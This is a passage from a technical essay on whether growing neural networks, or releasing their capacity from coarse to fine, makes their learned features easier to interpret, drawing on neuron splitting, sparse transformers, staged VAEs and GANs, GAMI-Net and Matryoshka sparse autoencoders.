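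However, dividing a neuron's inputs between two new neurons can change what the network computes. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 and inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the new neurons keep the bias of −1, they output max(0, *a* − 1) and max(0, *b* − 1), which are always 0, so neither detects the combination. Whether a split helps therefore depends on whether the inputs it separates belong to different features or are parts of the same one.

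### Splitting neurons without adding weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried this on networks with a single hidden layer. In their main task, each input is either on or off, and the inputs are divided into separate groups of four, called clauses. The network should answer yes if all four inputs in at least one clause are on. Each clause counts as a feature, so the researchers know how many features there are and which inputs belong to each.

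They trained a narrow network for 25 epochs, when its accuracy was close to its final level. They then replaced each neuron with α sub-neurons and divided its incoming weights among them, so that no two sub-neurons from the same neuron shared an input. Each sub-neuron received a copy of the original bias and outgoing weights. To keep the number of nonzero weights the same, they removed as many of the smallest weights as the copying had added. For example, with 32 inputs, eight neurons, one output and α = 2, the outgoing weights increase from 8 to 16, so the method removes eight weights to keep the total at 264. They then trained the split network and an unsplit one for another 25 epochs.

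Kong and colleagues divided the inputs either at random or with a clause-aware split, which kept each clause's four inputs together. In an example with eight clauses, eight neurons and α = 2, they trained for 1,000 epochs before the split and 1,000 after it. The unsplit network reached 78.7% accuracy, the randomly split one 88.7% and the clause-aware one 99.4%. Half of the examples were positive, so guessing would score 50%.

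The weights also became easier to read after the clause-aware split. A neuron can detect a clause if it has positive weights on all four of the clause's inputs, a negative bias that keeps it inactive unless all four are on, and a positive outgoing weight. This pattern was clear for four of the eight clauses in the unsplit network and for all eight after the clause-aware split. After the random split, the patterns were more fragmented across neurons.

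In separate runs with the usual 25 epochs before and after the split, Kong and colleagues measured the total capacity of all clauses and the average cosine similarity between the weight vectors of different neurons. Every network started with eight neurons, and each figure is an average over five trials:

| Clauses | Measure | Unsplit | Clause-aware split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Total capacity | 1.896 | 2.740 | 2.780 |
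| 3 | Neuron similarity | 0.332 | 0.230 | 0.243 |
| 8 | Total capacity | 3.944 | 6.977 | 6.848 |
| 8 | Neuron similarity | 0.291 | 0.150 | 0.171 |
| 32 | Total capacity | 7.699 | 16.87 | 13.80 |
| 32 | Neuron similarity | 0.262 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

With eight clauses, splitting raised the average capacity per clause from 0.49 to about 0.87, so the clauses overlapped much less. With 32 clauses, the unsplit network's total capacity was already close to its limit of 8. The published tables don't give the splitting factor α, but a total capacity of 16.87 is impossible with 16 neurons, so those networks were presumably split four ways.

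### How much of the change is automatic?

Part of the improvement comes directly from deleting connections. Sub-neurons of the same original neuron share no inputs, so their cosine similarity is zero. Sub-neurons of two different neurons also become less similar. If each receives a random half of the inputs, they share about a quarter of all inputs, and their dot product falls to about a quarter of its previous value. The product of their lengths falls only to about half, so their cosine similarity is roughly halved. With a four-way split, cosine similarity falls to about a quarter of its original value.

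The split alone would therefore reduce a similarity of 0.291 to about 0.14 with α = 2 and to 0.07 with α = 4, before any further training. The published values of 0.150 and 0.171 are no lower than 0.14. Dividing the inputs also raises capacity directly, as in the example with *a* and *b*. The features do overlap less, but this doesn't show that the network used its new neurons to learn a cleaner arrangement. Measuring similarity and capacity immediately after the split and again at the end of training would separate the effect of the split from that of later training.

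Neither capacity nor similarity explains why clause-aware splitting was so much more accurate in the illustrative run. With eight clauses, the two kinds of split scored nearly the same on both measures, though these figures come from the shorter runs. Both measures can improve when a split spreads a clause's inputs across several neurons, which makes the clause harder to detect.

Kong and colleagues also looked for more direct signs of separation by tracing which connections contributed when a particular clause was satisfied. Different clauses generally shared fewer connections after a clause-aware split. Groups of inputs with similar weights also matched the true clauses better, but this was partly built in, because the split had already put each clause's inputs together. Kong and colleagues call these analyses preliminary and say the method isn't primarily meant as an interpretability tool.

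### Fewer collisions, but missing clauses

In the theory behind the method, a collision occurs when one neuron receives all the inputs of two different clauses. In an unsplit network, every neuron receives every input, so each neuron has one collision for every pair of clauses. Eight clauses form 28 pairs, so a network with eight neurons has 8 × 28 = 224 collisions.

After the split, a sub-neuron receives a given input with probability 1/α. If each clause has *k* inputs, the sub-neuron receives all the inputs of a particular pair of clauses with probability about 1/α²ᵏ. Because there are α times as many neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about α²ᵏ⁻¹. For α = 2 and *k* = 4, this is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves fewer than two collisions.

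A neuron can detect a clause by itself only if it receives all of the clause's inputs, so the split must also leave at least one suitable neuron for every clause. If *C* is the number of clauses and *r* the original number of neurons, the probability that at least one clause has no such neuron is at most about

C · exp(−r/αᵏ⁻¹)

With *C* = *r* = 8, α = 2 and *k* = 4, the bound is 8/e, or about 2.9. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. The expression also approximates the expected number of missing clauses, so a random split would typically leave about three of the eight clauses without a neuron that receives all their inputs. The original network would need at least 41 neurons to bring the bound below 5%, and with that many neurons for eight clauses, sharing would be largely unnecessary.

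The theory therefore can't fully explain the gain from random splitting, which improved accuracy by ten points in the illustrative run even though it was likely to break up some clauses completely. Several neurons that each receive part of a clause may together provide enough evidence for a good guess, but such neurons would still be hard to interpret. After a random two-way split of 32 inputs, a sub-neuron receives on average two of the four inputs of every clause, so it could respond to parts of all eight clauses without producing a collision by this definition.

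With clause-aware splitting, if each of the 16 sub-neurons receives four whole clauses, each has six collisions, for a total of 96. The random split's expected total is under two, yet the clause-aware network was more accurate. Keeping related inputs together evidently mattered more than minimising collisions.

### Earlier splits gave better accuracy

Kong and colleagues also varied when the split happened in a network with eight neurons. The network classified CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 categories) using features from CLIP, a previously trained image model. With total training time fixed, earlier random splits gave higher final accuracy, although even late splits did better than no split. The researchers suggest that an early split lets neurons specialise sooner.

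Starting narrow therefore had no benefit of its own in this comparison. The wider, sparser architecture helped, and introducing it later reduced the gain. The next step would be to train the wide, sparse network from random weights, with no narrow phase. If that network did at least as well, that would be evidence against growing the network. Other researchers have trained wide, sparse networks from scratch, but Kong and colleagues don't report this control for their own method.

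The timing comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether earlier splits also gave higher capacity or less similar neurons. A network that splits late has less time to adapt after the split, which could hurt accuracy even if its neurons are just as specialised.

One possible advantage of adding neurons later is that the trained weights might indicate which inputs belong together. To test this on images, Kong and colleagues grouped inputs that had similar weights in the trained network and used the groups to guide the split. With eight original neurons on CIFAR-100, the guided split did no better than a random one (65.7% versus 65.9%), though both beat the unsplit network (57.8%).

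The guided split did much better than a random split in some tests where an image-processing network trained jointly with the classifier. With eight neurons and 512 image features, it reached 42.3% accuracy, against 14.9% for the random split. But the unsplit network scored 1.0%, the same as guessing among 100 classes, so the groups probably didn't reflect well-learned features.

Another control tested whether the inputs had to be divided without overlap. It used the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights, but chose each sub-neuron's inputs independently:

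| Original neurons | Unsplit (%) | Overlapping inputs (%) | Disjoint inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

Most of the large gains in Kong and colleagues' results came from spreading the weights over more neurons, although they conclude that disjoint inputs are essential and that extra width alone is not enough. With eight neurons, overlapping inputs provided seven of the eight points gained, and with four neurons, overlapping and disjoint inputs performed about equally. In the wider networks, only disjoint inputs gave any improvement, and it was small.

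Disjoint inputs may also do better because a disjoint split keeps nearly all the weights the network has already trained. If two sub-neurons each get an independently chosen half of the inputs, about a quarter of the original neuron's inputs reach neither, so the network loses part of what it had learned. The control doesn't separate the effect of this loss from the effect of more overlap.

### Sharing with neurons to spare

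Features may share neurons even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), call this incidental polysemanticity. Random initial weights can by chance assign two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections. Regularisation and noise in the neurons' activity can each cause this. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

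A simple invented model shows how easily this can happen. Suppose each of eight features settles on the neuron that responds to it most strongly at the start, and every neuron is equally likely to be that one. With 64 neurons, the chance that at least two features share a neuron is about 37%. With only eight, it is 99.8%, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If the features stayed where they first settled, adding 56 neurons later wouldn't separate them, so the grown network would be much more likely to have shared neurons than one that started with all 64.

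Real features may move to new neurons during training, particularly if sharing a neuron increases the error. If it doesn't, moving either feature to a new neuron wouldn't lower the loss.

The starting conditions can also reduce sharing. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) initialised neurons with biases that were negative on average, so they needed stronger input to become active. The trained network had about as little sharing as the best one trained with a penalty on activity, and its loss was no higher. The paper attributes the effect to path dependence, so the growth schedule could in principle matter too. But the experiment changed the initial biases rather than the number of neurons, and starting with few neurons might increase sharing instead.

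Some sharing reflects real relationships between features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the days of the week as an example. A model might represent all seven in the same few dimensions because their order and weekly cycle matter. Giving each day its own neuron would increase the capacity given to each day but could hide the cycle. The paper distinguishes this from sharing between unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. An investigator would usually want to undo that second kind of sharing.

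Shared neurons can also be readable to an investigator who knows how the features combine. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studied small networks that compute Boolean formulas and found that a particular set of neurons can serve as a feature's code. The inputs needed for the feature have matching weights on those neurons, which all perform the same calculation. In a simple constructed network, for example, neurons 4 and 10 each detect when inputs 3 and 6 are both on.

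The sets of neurons that encode different features overlap, so individual neurons are polysemantic. Adler and colleagues still worked out the complete computation of several small networks from the pattern of positive, negative and zero weights. They also found that accuracy breaks down when the number of these codes in a network exceeds a limit. Extra neurons could make room for more codes or reduce the overlap between them, but understanding a feature would still require finding its code.

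### Starting with every connection and removing most of them

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which had much smaller circuits than dense models with equal loss, were trained in the reverse order from a growing network, starting with every connection available and keeping fewer as training went on. After every training step, the method kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share it kept fell steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end.

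If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly to one in a thousand by halfway through training, about half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through, and about 10% are nonzero after 45% of training. The share then stays fixed for the second half, but the set of surviving connections can change throughout training. The method calculates gradients for the zero weights too, so a removed connection can return if an update makes its weight larger than that of a surviving connection.

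This process left some very small circuits. To choose the right closing quotation mark, one model needed 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. The circuit's four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit used 9. Understanding those 9 would explain how the model chooses the quotation mark, but not everything else these components do. Only some of the circuit's nodes responded to a single concept across all the training data. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

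*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that a single weight can also contribute differently to each of many circuits. Sparsity reduces the number of connections to examine, but an explanation found on one task may not cover everything a connection does.

Gao and colleagues made their transformers wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, much as Kong and colleagues did with smaller networks. The wider transformers had lower loss and smaller circuits. These transformers had all their neurons from the start, so the benefit of spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons doesn't depend on adding the neurons later.

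The order of removal seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for the loss. Gao and colleagues found that removing weights gradually helped training substantially, but only if the learning rate rose as the network became sparser. But some schedules that removed most weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss, though they don't say whether the circuits were equally small. In many of their models, a programming error also made the biases and the weights that convert tokens to and from the internal representation become sparse abruptly, midway through training. Correcting the error made the models' performance and interpretability very slightly worse, so the researchers kept it.

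The main disadvantage is that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. Many neurons also became permanently inactive. To reduce this, Gao and colleagues usually left every neuron with at least four nonzero weights, but they suspect this kept some irrelevant neurons active and made randomly chosen neurons look less specialised.

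Training for longer on more data didn't generally help interpretability either. The loss improved, but the circuits usually became larger. Kong and colleagues' timing result might therefore hold for accuracy but not for interpretability. Splitting earlier gives the final architecture more time to train, which could lower the loss and still produce a more complicated solution.

### Letting connections come and go

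Dynamic sparse training repeatedly removes some connections and adds others, keeping the total roughly constant. Unlike ordinary growth, it can undo an early choice, but this doesn't by itself favour an arrangement that is easier to interpret. If a neuron is connected to features *a* and *b*, the method could remove its connection to *b* and connect *b* to an unused neuron. Many methods remove the smallest weights first, though, so if both weights are large, both connections stay and the neuron remains shared.

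Kong and colleagues combined this approach with neuron splitting. After a random split, they periodically activated some missing connections at random and removed an equal number of the smallest weights. On CIFAR-100, with the best settings they found, this improved accuracy over a fixed random split by 4.5% with four original neurons, 1.9% with eight and 0.5% with sixteen. The first random assignment therefore wasn't ideal, but they report only accuracy for this test, so it isn't clear whether the new connections reduced sharing.

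Their version follows RigL, a method that Evci and others introduced in 2020. According to Gao and colleagues, RigL is similar to their own method apart from a slightly different rule for removing weights. In both, connections can disappear and return during training. The difference from growth lies mainly in what is available at each stage:

| Method | Start of training | Later in training | Can early connections disappear? |
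|---|---|---|---|
| Growth by copying | Few neurons | More neurons and connections | Not through the growth step |
| Fixed-parameter splitting | Few neurons, all connected | More neurons, same number of nonzero weights | A few, at the split |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Many neurons, all connected | Same neurons, far fewer connections | Yes, and they can return |
| Dynamic sparse training | Many neurons, few connections | Same number of connections, differently arranged | Yes |

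A fair comparison would give the networks from all four methods the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, which would require pruning the network grown by copying. It would also include a fifth network with a sparse set of connections fixed from the first training step. The clause task suits this comparison because the researchers know the true features. For networks with equal loss, they could count how many clauses each active neuron responds to and check whether silencing a neuron affects only the clauses it seems to detect. If the network with fixed connections did as well as the others on these measures, neither adding neurons later nor removing connections during training would be needed to reduce sharing.

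## Does releasing capacity from coarse to fine separate the parts of what is learned?

When Kong and colleagues split neurons, they added all the new ones at once and did not assign any of them a particular role. A designer can instead release capacity in an order that follows the structure of the problem, such as outlines before details, or single variables before combinations of them. If each new portion of capacity learns only what the earlier portions did not, an investigator knows in advance what kind of thing to look for in it.

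Researchers have released three kinds of capacity from coarse to fine: the information that can pass through a bottleneck, the resolution of images, and the number of variables that one part of a network can combine. In each case, something other than the schedule could explain the results, because full-size networks tend to learn strong patterns before weak ones anyway, and an architecture or a loss can impose an order without a schedule.

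### A bottleneck that widens during training

An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and to reconstruct the image from it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. A quantity called the KL divergence measures how far the range is from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. For one coordinate, it is

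KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the KL is zero and the coordinate carries no information. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the KL is about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The average KL, summed over the coordinates, is an upper limit on how much information the code can carry.

An earlier method, β-VAE, multiplies the KL by a fixed penalty β and so keeps the bottleneck narrow throughout training. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, set a target instead:

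loss = reconstruction error + γ · |KL − C|

With γ at 1,000, a gap of 0.1 nats between the KL and C adds 100 to the loss, so the KL stays close to C. Burgess and colleagues raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes on a black background. The network has all its units from the start, so, as with Elman's widening memory, this is staged growth only in a broad sense.

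To see what a network does with extra capacity, they first trained a simplified model that received the true factors behind each image and had to decide how precisely to pass each one on. As C rose, its reconstructions improved in this order:

| Capacity (nats) | What the reconstructions captured |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Position |
| 7.3 | Position and scale |
| 15.4 | Position, scale and shape |
| 23.8 | Position, scale, shape and rotation |

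Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes almost every pixel along its edges wrong. The table shows which factor helps most at each capacity, but this model received the factors already separated. A network given only pixels might still mix them.

### Why a narrow channel could keep factors apart

Burgess and colleagues' explanation depends on a VAE adding noise to each coordinate independently. Suppose, for example, that two unrelated factors, each with a variance of 1, have to pass through two coordinates. The first factor matters a lot to the picture, so its mean squared error can be at most 0.01, while the second factor's can be as high as 0.25. Sending such a factor with a mean squared error of D takes ½ · ln(1/D) nats. With one coordinate for each factor, the first takes 2.3 nats and the second 0.7, for a total of 3.0.

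If the coordinates instead carry the sum and the difference of the factors, each divided by √2, the error in either factor is the average of the errors in the two coordinates. Keeping that average at 0.01 takes at least 4.6 nats, with an error of 0.01 in each coordinate. A limit of 3 nats therefore favors separating the factors.

The reason to separate the two factors disappears if both need the same precision, because a mixed code then needs no more capacity than a separate one. This applies to horizontal and vertical position, which took equal shares of the capacity in the simplified model. The argument also requires the channel to be narrow, but not to widen. In an earlier demonstration with a blob that varied only in position, Burgess and colleagues used a fixed β of 150, and the network represented the two directions with two coordinates, while a standard VAE spread them over four.

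After training a real VAE on coloured shapes with a rising C, they changed one coordinate at a time and looked at the resulting images. Separate coordinates controlled vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, and three more controlled colour. The reconstructions were also much sharper than with a fixed β. However, they judged the separation by eye and did not train a comparison network with C at 25 nats from the first step, so the improvement could come from having a target for the information rather than from raising that target. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that a hand-made schedule for C is hard to control and might make the separation worse on some datasets.

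### Adding latent coordinates level by level

In *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020) made the comparison that Burgess and colleagues had left out, using a network that gains parts during training. They started from the variational ladder autoencoder, which attaches separate groups of latent coordinates at different depths. Their grown version first trains only the deepest group, then adds progressively shallower groups one at a time. The deepest group's signal already passes through every level of the encoder and decoder, so each growth step adds coordinates and the layers that connect them but doesn't make the network deeper.

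The new parts fade in over 5,000 training steps, and a weak penalty keeps the groups not yet added close to the standard range. With both precautions, 87% of runs trained successfully, and without them none did.

The grown and full-size networks had the same number of coordinates and training steps. Li and colleagues scored them with the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures, for each true factor, how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about it than the second most informative. The gap is 0.8 if one coordinate carries 90% of the information about an object's colour and the next carries 10%, and 0 if two coordinates share the colour equally. A coordinate that mixes colour with size can still score well, so they added a second measure that compares, for each coordinate, the two factors it reflects most.

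The grown networks did clearly better than the full-size ones on both gaps, on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of computer-drawn rooms that vary in six known factors. Their lead was smaller on a third, more lenient score, and on 3DShapes the two kinds of network had overlapping scores. Another growing VAE, which adds coordinates at a single depth and has to preserve what its smaller predecessor learned, did worse on 3DShapes than both the grown and the full-size networks, so evidently not every way of growing a network helps.

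Li and colleagues also estimated how much information about the image each group carried. If the groups hold separate information, their amounts should add up to the amount in the whole code, so the excess of the sum over the whole measures their overlap:

| | Deepest group | Middle group | Shallowest group | Whole code | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, full-size | 4.41 | 4.69 | 5.01 | 12.75 | 1.36 |
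| 3DShapes, grown | 6.94 | 6.07 | 0.00 | 13.02 | about 0 |
| MNIST, full-size | 8.28 | 8.89 | 7.86 | 11.04 | 13.99 |
| MNIST, grown | 9.83 | 8.24 | 6.28 | 10.93 | 13.42 |

On 3DShapes, the factors separated cleanly. The deepest group controlled the three colours, the middle group controlled scale, shape and orientation, and nothing was left for the last group to learn. During the first stage, the deepest group encoded 10.59 nats, with several factors mixed together. When the middle group was added, the deepest group fell to 6.94 nats and the middle group rose to 5.98. Part of what the deepest group had encoded moved to the middle group, which couldn't have happened if the deepest group had been frozen.

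On MNIST's handwritten digits, the same schedule barely reduced the overlap. Identifying one of the 60,000 training images takes about 11 nats of information. The deepest group alone carried 9.83 nats, so the other groups mostly repeated information it already contained.

The division on 3DShapes also depended on the size of the steps. Li and colleagues suggest that a network should ideally have as many coordinates as the data have factors. They tried this on 3DShapes with three groups of two coordinates, which held 6.83, 6.66 and 5.80 nats out of a total of 13.07. These sum to 6.2 nats more than the total, a far larger overlap than in the full-size network with nine coordinates. With two groups of three, the overlap was only 0.3. Matching the first step to a natural division in the data seems to matter as much as growing the network at all, and with unfamiliar data nobody knows where that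 division is.

The order also does not clearly run from abstract to concrete. On 3DShapes, the group that was supposed to be the most abstract learned colours, probably because walls and floors fill most of the picture.

### Assumptions and seeds

It is doubtful that any schedule can find the true factors by itself, because different sets of factors can produce the same images. Suppose the images come from two independent factors, *a* and *b*, each with a standard normal distribution. The mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that undoes the mixing produces exactly the same images from them, so we cannot tell from the images, however many we have, which pair is the true one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such fully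 mixed alternatives exist for any set of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, not only for normal ones.

The theorem allows a method to succeed in practice, but only through a built-in assumption that happens to suit the data. For a narrow bottleneck, the assumption is that the factors people care about differ in how much they affect the pixels. This works well for the position and rotation of a white shape, but it would work badly for a small shadow on a chest X-ray, which changes very few pixels even though it matters a great deal to a doctor.

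Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, six regularisation strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for every combination. One of the six was Burgess and colleagues' method of gradually raising capacity. No method was consistently better than the others. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seeds, and a model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

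A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the rising-capacity method was much more sensitive to its settings than the other methods. The coordinates of its average codes were also strongly correlated, although the method is meant to keep them independent.

The study doesn't cover Li and colleagues' method, which came later, but their scores are vulnerable to the same problem. They ran each setting three to five times and averaged the best three runs. If scores vary normally between seeds, the best three of five runs average about 0.55 standard deviations above the true mean, while averaging all of three runs adds no such bias. A method that got more runs, or whose results varied more, would therefore look better than it is.

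The difficulty of choosing a run may be a bigger problem for interpretability than the variation between runs. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise a well-separated model without knowing the true factors. Settings that scored best on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and measure. Someone who uses a staged VAE to discover unknown factors therefore can't reliably tell whether a given run has found them.

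### Images that grow from 4 × 4 pixels

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that turns random numbers into images trains against a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, started both networks on images of 4 × 4 pixels, then repeatedly added layers to both and doubled the resolution, up to 1024 × 1024. During each transition, they blended the old image, enlarged, with the new one, raising the new image's share from 0 to 1. All the older layers kept training.

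In a test at 128 × 128 pixels, Karras and colleagues added growth to an existing design and kept the other training settings the same. They measured the distance between the statistics of small patches in generated and real images. Growth reduced the average distance from 9.28 to 4.28 for faces and from 11.25 to 7.60 for bedrooms. The large-scale statistics settled early in training and the finer ones followed, one resolution after another. Without growth, all scales improved at about the same pace.

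The discriminator sees real images shrunk to the current resolution, so the training data become more detailed as the networks grow. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of growing the networks from the effect of changing the data. Karras and colleagues measured image quality and training speed, but did not examine what individual units had learned.

### What the units of a grown GAN respond to

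In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined the units themselves. Each unit in these generators produces a small map of where in the image it is active. Bau and colleagues enlarged each map, kept the strongly active region, and compared it with the areas that a separate image-labelling network had marked as sofa, window, tree and so on. They scored the match with the same overlap measure that Wang and Farrahi used for their saliency maps. In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34, whatever the tables' colour, material or angle.

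They applied this to a progressive GAN with 14 layers that generated images of living rooms. The units of the first layer matched almost nothing, apart from two that tended to match ceilings. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects. From layer 10 on, units matched materials, edges and colours.

Two checks make these labels more credible than the scores alone, which only had to exceed 0.05 to count. In the first, people described the image patches that most strongly activated each of 512 units in one layer. About two fifths of the units (201) were readable in the sense that at least half of the descriptions used the same word. In the second, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units at a time in a generator of conference rooms. Removing the units for people, curtains or windows erased most of those objects and left the rest of the picture in place, while removing the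 units for tables or chairs only shrank them.

These are real interventions on parts with a stated meaning, and few grown networks have passed such a test. But each object depended on a set of units, not a single one, and every generator in the study had been grown, so there was no ungrown generator for comparison. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator extra information about how much a batch of images varied raised the number of different concepts that units matched by more than 40%. A further change, which rescaled the activity at each pixel, raised the number of units that matched a concept by 19%. Design details unrelated to the growth schedule therefore had a sizeable effect on how readable the units were.

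Neither study compared the interpretability of units with and without growth, so the studies don't show that growing the network in stages produced the sofa and window units. The order of the layers is also weak evidence for an effect of growth, because a generator of this kind works at low resolution in its early layers and at high resolution in its late ones, whether or not the layers were added in stages. A layer that operates on an 8 × 8 grid can set the position of a wooden table but can't draw its grain.

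### Coarse-to-fine control after growth was dropped

The most useful comparison is StyleGAN, a later model from Karras's group, released in 2018. It still grew its generator in stages, but also fed a separate control signal, called a style, into each layer. Taking the coarse layers' styles from another image changes a face's pose and shape, while taking the fine layers' styles changes mainly its colours.

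StyleGAN2, published in 2020, dropped progressive growing because it left visible flaws, such as teeth that stayed in one place in the picture while the head turned. The researchers' explanation was that each resolution had served for a while as the final output, so its layers learned to produce the finest details they could and kept doing so after they became intermediate layers. The early limit on capacity thus had a lasting, harmful effect. A similar problem occurs when every layer of a classifier trains with its own classifier attached, since in both cases a layer learns to finish a task that it should leave to later layers.

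The replacement had all its resolutions from the start, with shortcuts that let each one contribute directly to the image. It still concentrated on coarse structure early in training and shifted to finer detail later, and the styles still gave separate control over coarse and fine properties. Because the replacement changed the connections as well as the schedule, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of growth. It does show that a generator can have coarse-to-fine control without being grown. That control probably comes from feeding a style into each resolution.

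### Single variables first, then pairs

Some models for tables of data, such as medical records or loan applications, are readable by design. They add up a constant, a curve for each variable and a surface for each of a few pairs of variables, and a person can plot each curve and surface. GAMI-Net, which Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto published in 2021, uses a small neural network for each curve and surface. It first trains all the one-variable networks and discards those that contribute little. Then it holds the rest fixed and trains a selection of two-variable networks on the error that is left. Finally, it adjusts everything together.

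The order matters because a two-variable network can represent any function of its inputs, including one that ignores one of them. Many different divisions between curves and surfaces therefore give identical predictions. Suppose *x₁* and *x₂* are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is *y = x₁x₂*. If only the one-variable parts are available at first, the best fit by squared error is

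¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½)

and the error that remains for the pair to learn is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½):

| x₁ | x₂ | y | First stage | Left for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |

If all the parts train together, the loss doesn't favour this division. The model may put all of *x₁x₂* into the pair and leave both curves flat. Someone looking at the curves would then conclude that *x₁* has no effect of its own, although changing it from 0 to 1 raises the average of *y* from 0 to ½.

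But a calculation after training can repair this. Lengerich, Tan and others described one, called purification, in 2020. It takes the average of the surface for each value of a variable, moves that average into the variable's curve, and repeats until every average is zero. In the example, the surface is 1 where both variables are 1 and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0 when *x₁* = 0 and ½ when *x₁* = 1. Moving these averages into the curve for *x₁* leaves 0 and 0 where *x₁* = 0, and −½ and ½ where *x₁* = 1. The averages for *x₂* are now −¼ and ¼, and moving those leaves ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, the same values the staged fit produced.

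The two methods agree because the first stage's best fit leaves an error that averages zero for every value of either variable, which is the condition that purification is meant to achieve. If the error instead averaged 0.1 over all the examples with *x₁* = 1, raising the curve by 0.1 at that point would reduce the squared error, so the fit could not be the best one. In this kind of model, staging therefore changes how the function is written down but not which function the model computes.

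It also doesn't guarantee the easiest description. Most people would find "*y* is 1 only when both inputs are 1" simpler than a constant, two slopes and a surface with alternating signs. The surface also depends on the data as well as the function. If *x₁* and *x₂* agree 80% of the time, with 0 and 1 still equally common, the surface for the same target is 0.1 when the inputs agree and −0.4 when they differ, while the curves keep their slope of ½. Someone comparing surfaces from two hospitals might therefore see a difference that reflects only how often the variables occur together.

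### Ordering capacity without staging it

Growing a network in stages makes the units added first more basic than the later ones. A loss can do the same while all the units train from the beginning. In nested dropout, which Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced in 2014, the units have a fixed order. For each training example, the method picks a random cut-off and switches off every unit after it. As a result, the first unit almost always works with few others, and the last is rarely switched on.

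For example, a linear autoencoder with two units can perfectly reconstruct data that vary in two unrelated directions, with variances of 4 and 1, from any two independent mixtures of those directions. This is the ambiguity behind Locatello and colleagues' theorem. If the second unit is switched off half the time, the error in those cases is 1 when the first unit carries the direction with variance 4 and 2.5 when it carries an even mixture, so minimizing the loss now favors the unmixed code.

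Training the first unit alone and adding the second later leads to the same code, but that code is less stable. Once both units are in place and the error is zero, the ordinary loss is equally low for every mixture of the two. Nothing in the loss keeps the first unit where it is, so noise in later training could gradually rotate the code. Nested dropout penalises such a rotation until the end of training, which makes it more dependable if the order of the units is what makes a code readable.

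Matryoshka sparse autoencoders apply this idea to interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder helps researchers interpret another network. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each of the network's activation vectors as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept. One common failure is feature absorption. If "animal" and "dog" have separate latents, describing a dog takes both, but if the "dog" latent includes the animal direction, it is enough alone. Training favors this because it penalizes using more latents. The "animal" latent then does not activate for dogs, so anyone using it to detect animals will miss them.

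The Matryoshka version has to reconstruct the activations several times, first using only the first few latents, then a longer part of the list, and finally all of them. The shortest list has too few latents to include one for "dog", so "animal" must be active for dogs too. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on artificial data in which specific features occur only together with their more general parents. Both autoencoders had as many latents as there were true features. In the standard one, parent latents failed to activate when one of their children did, while the Matryoshka one recovered the true features.

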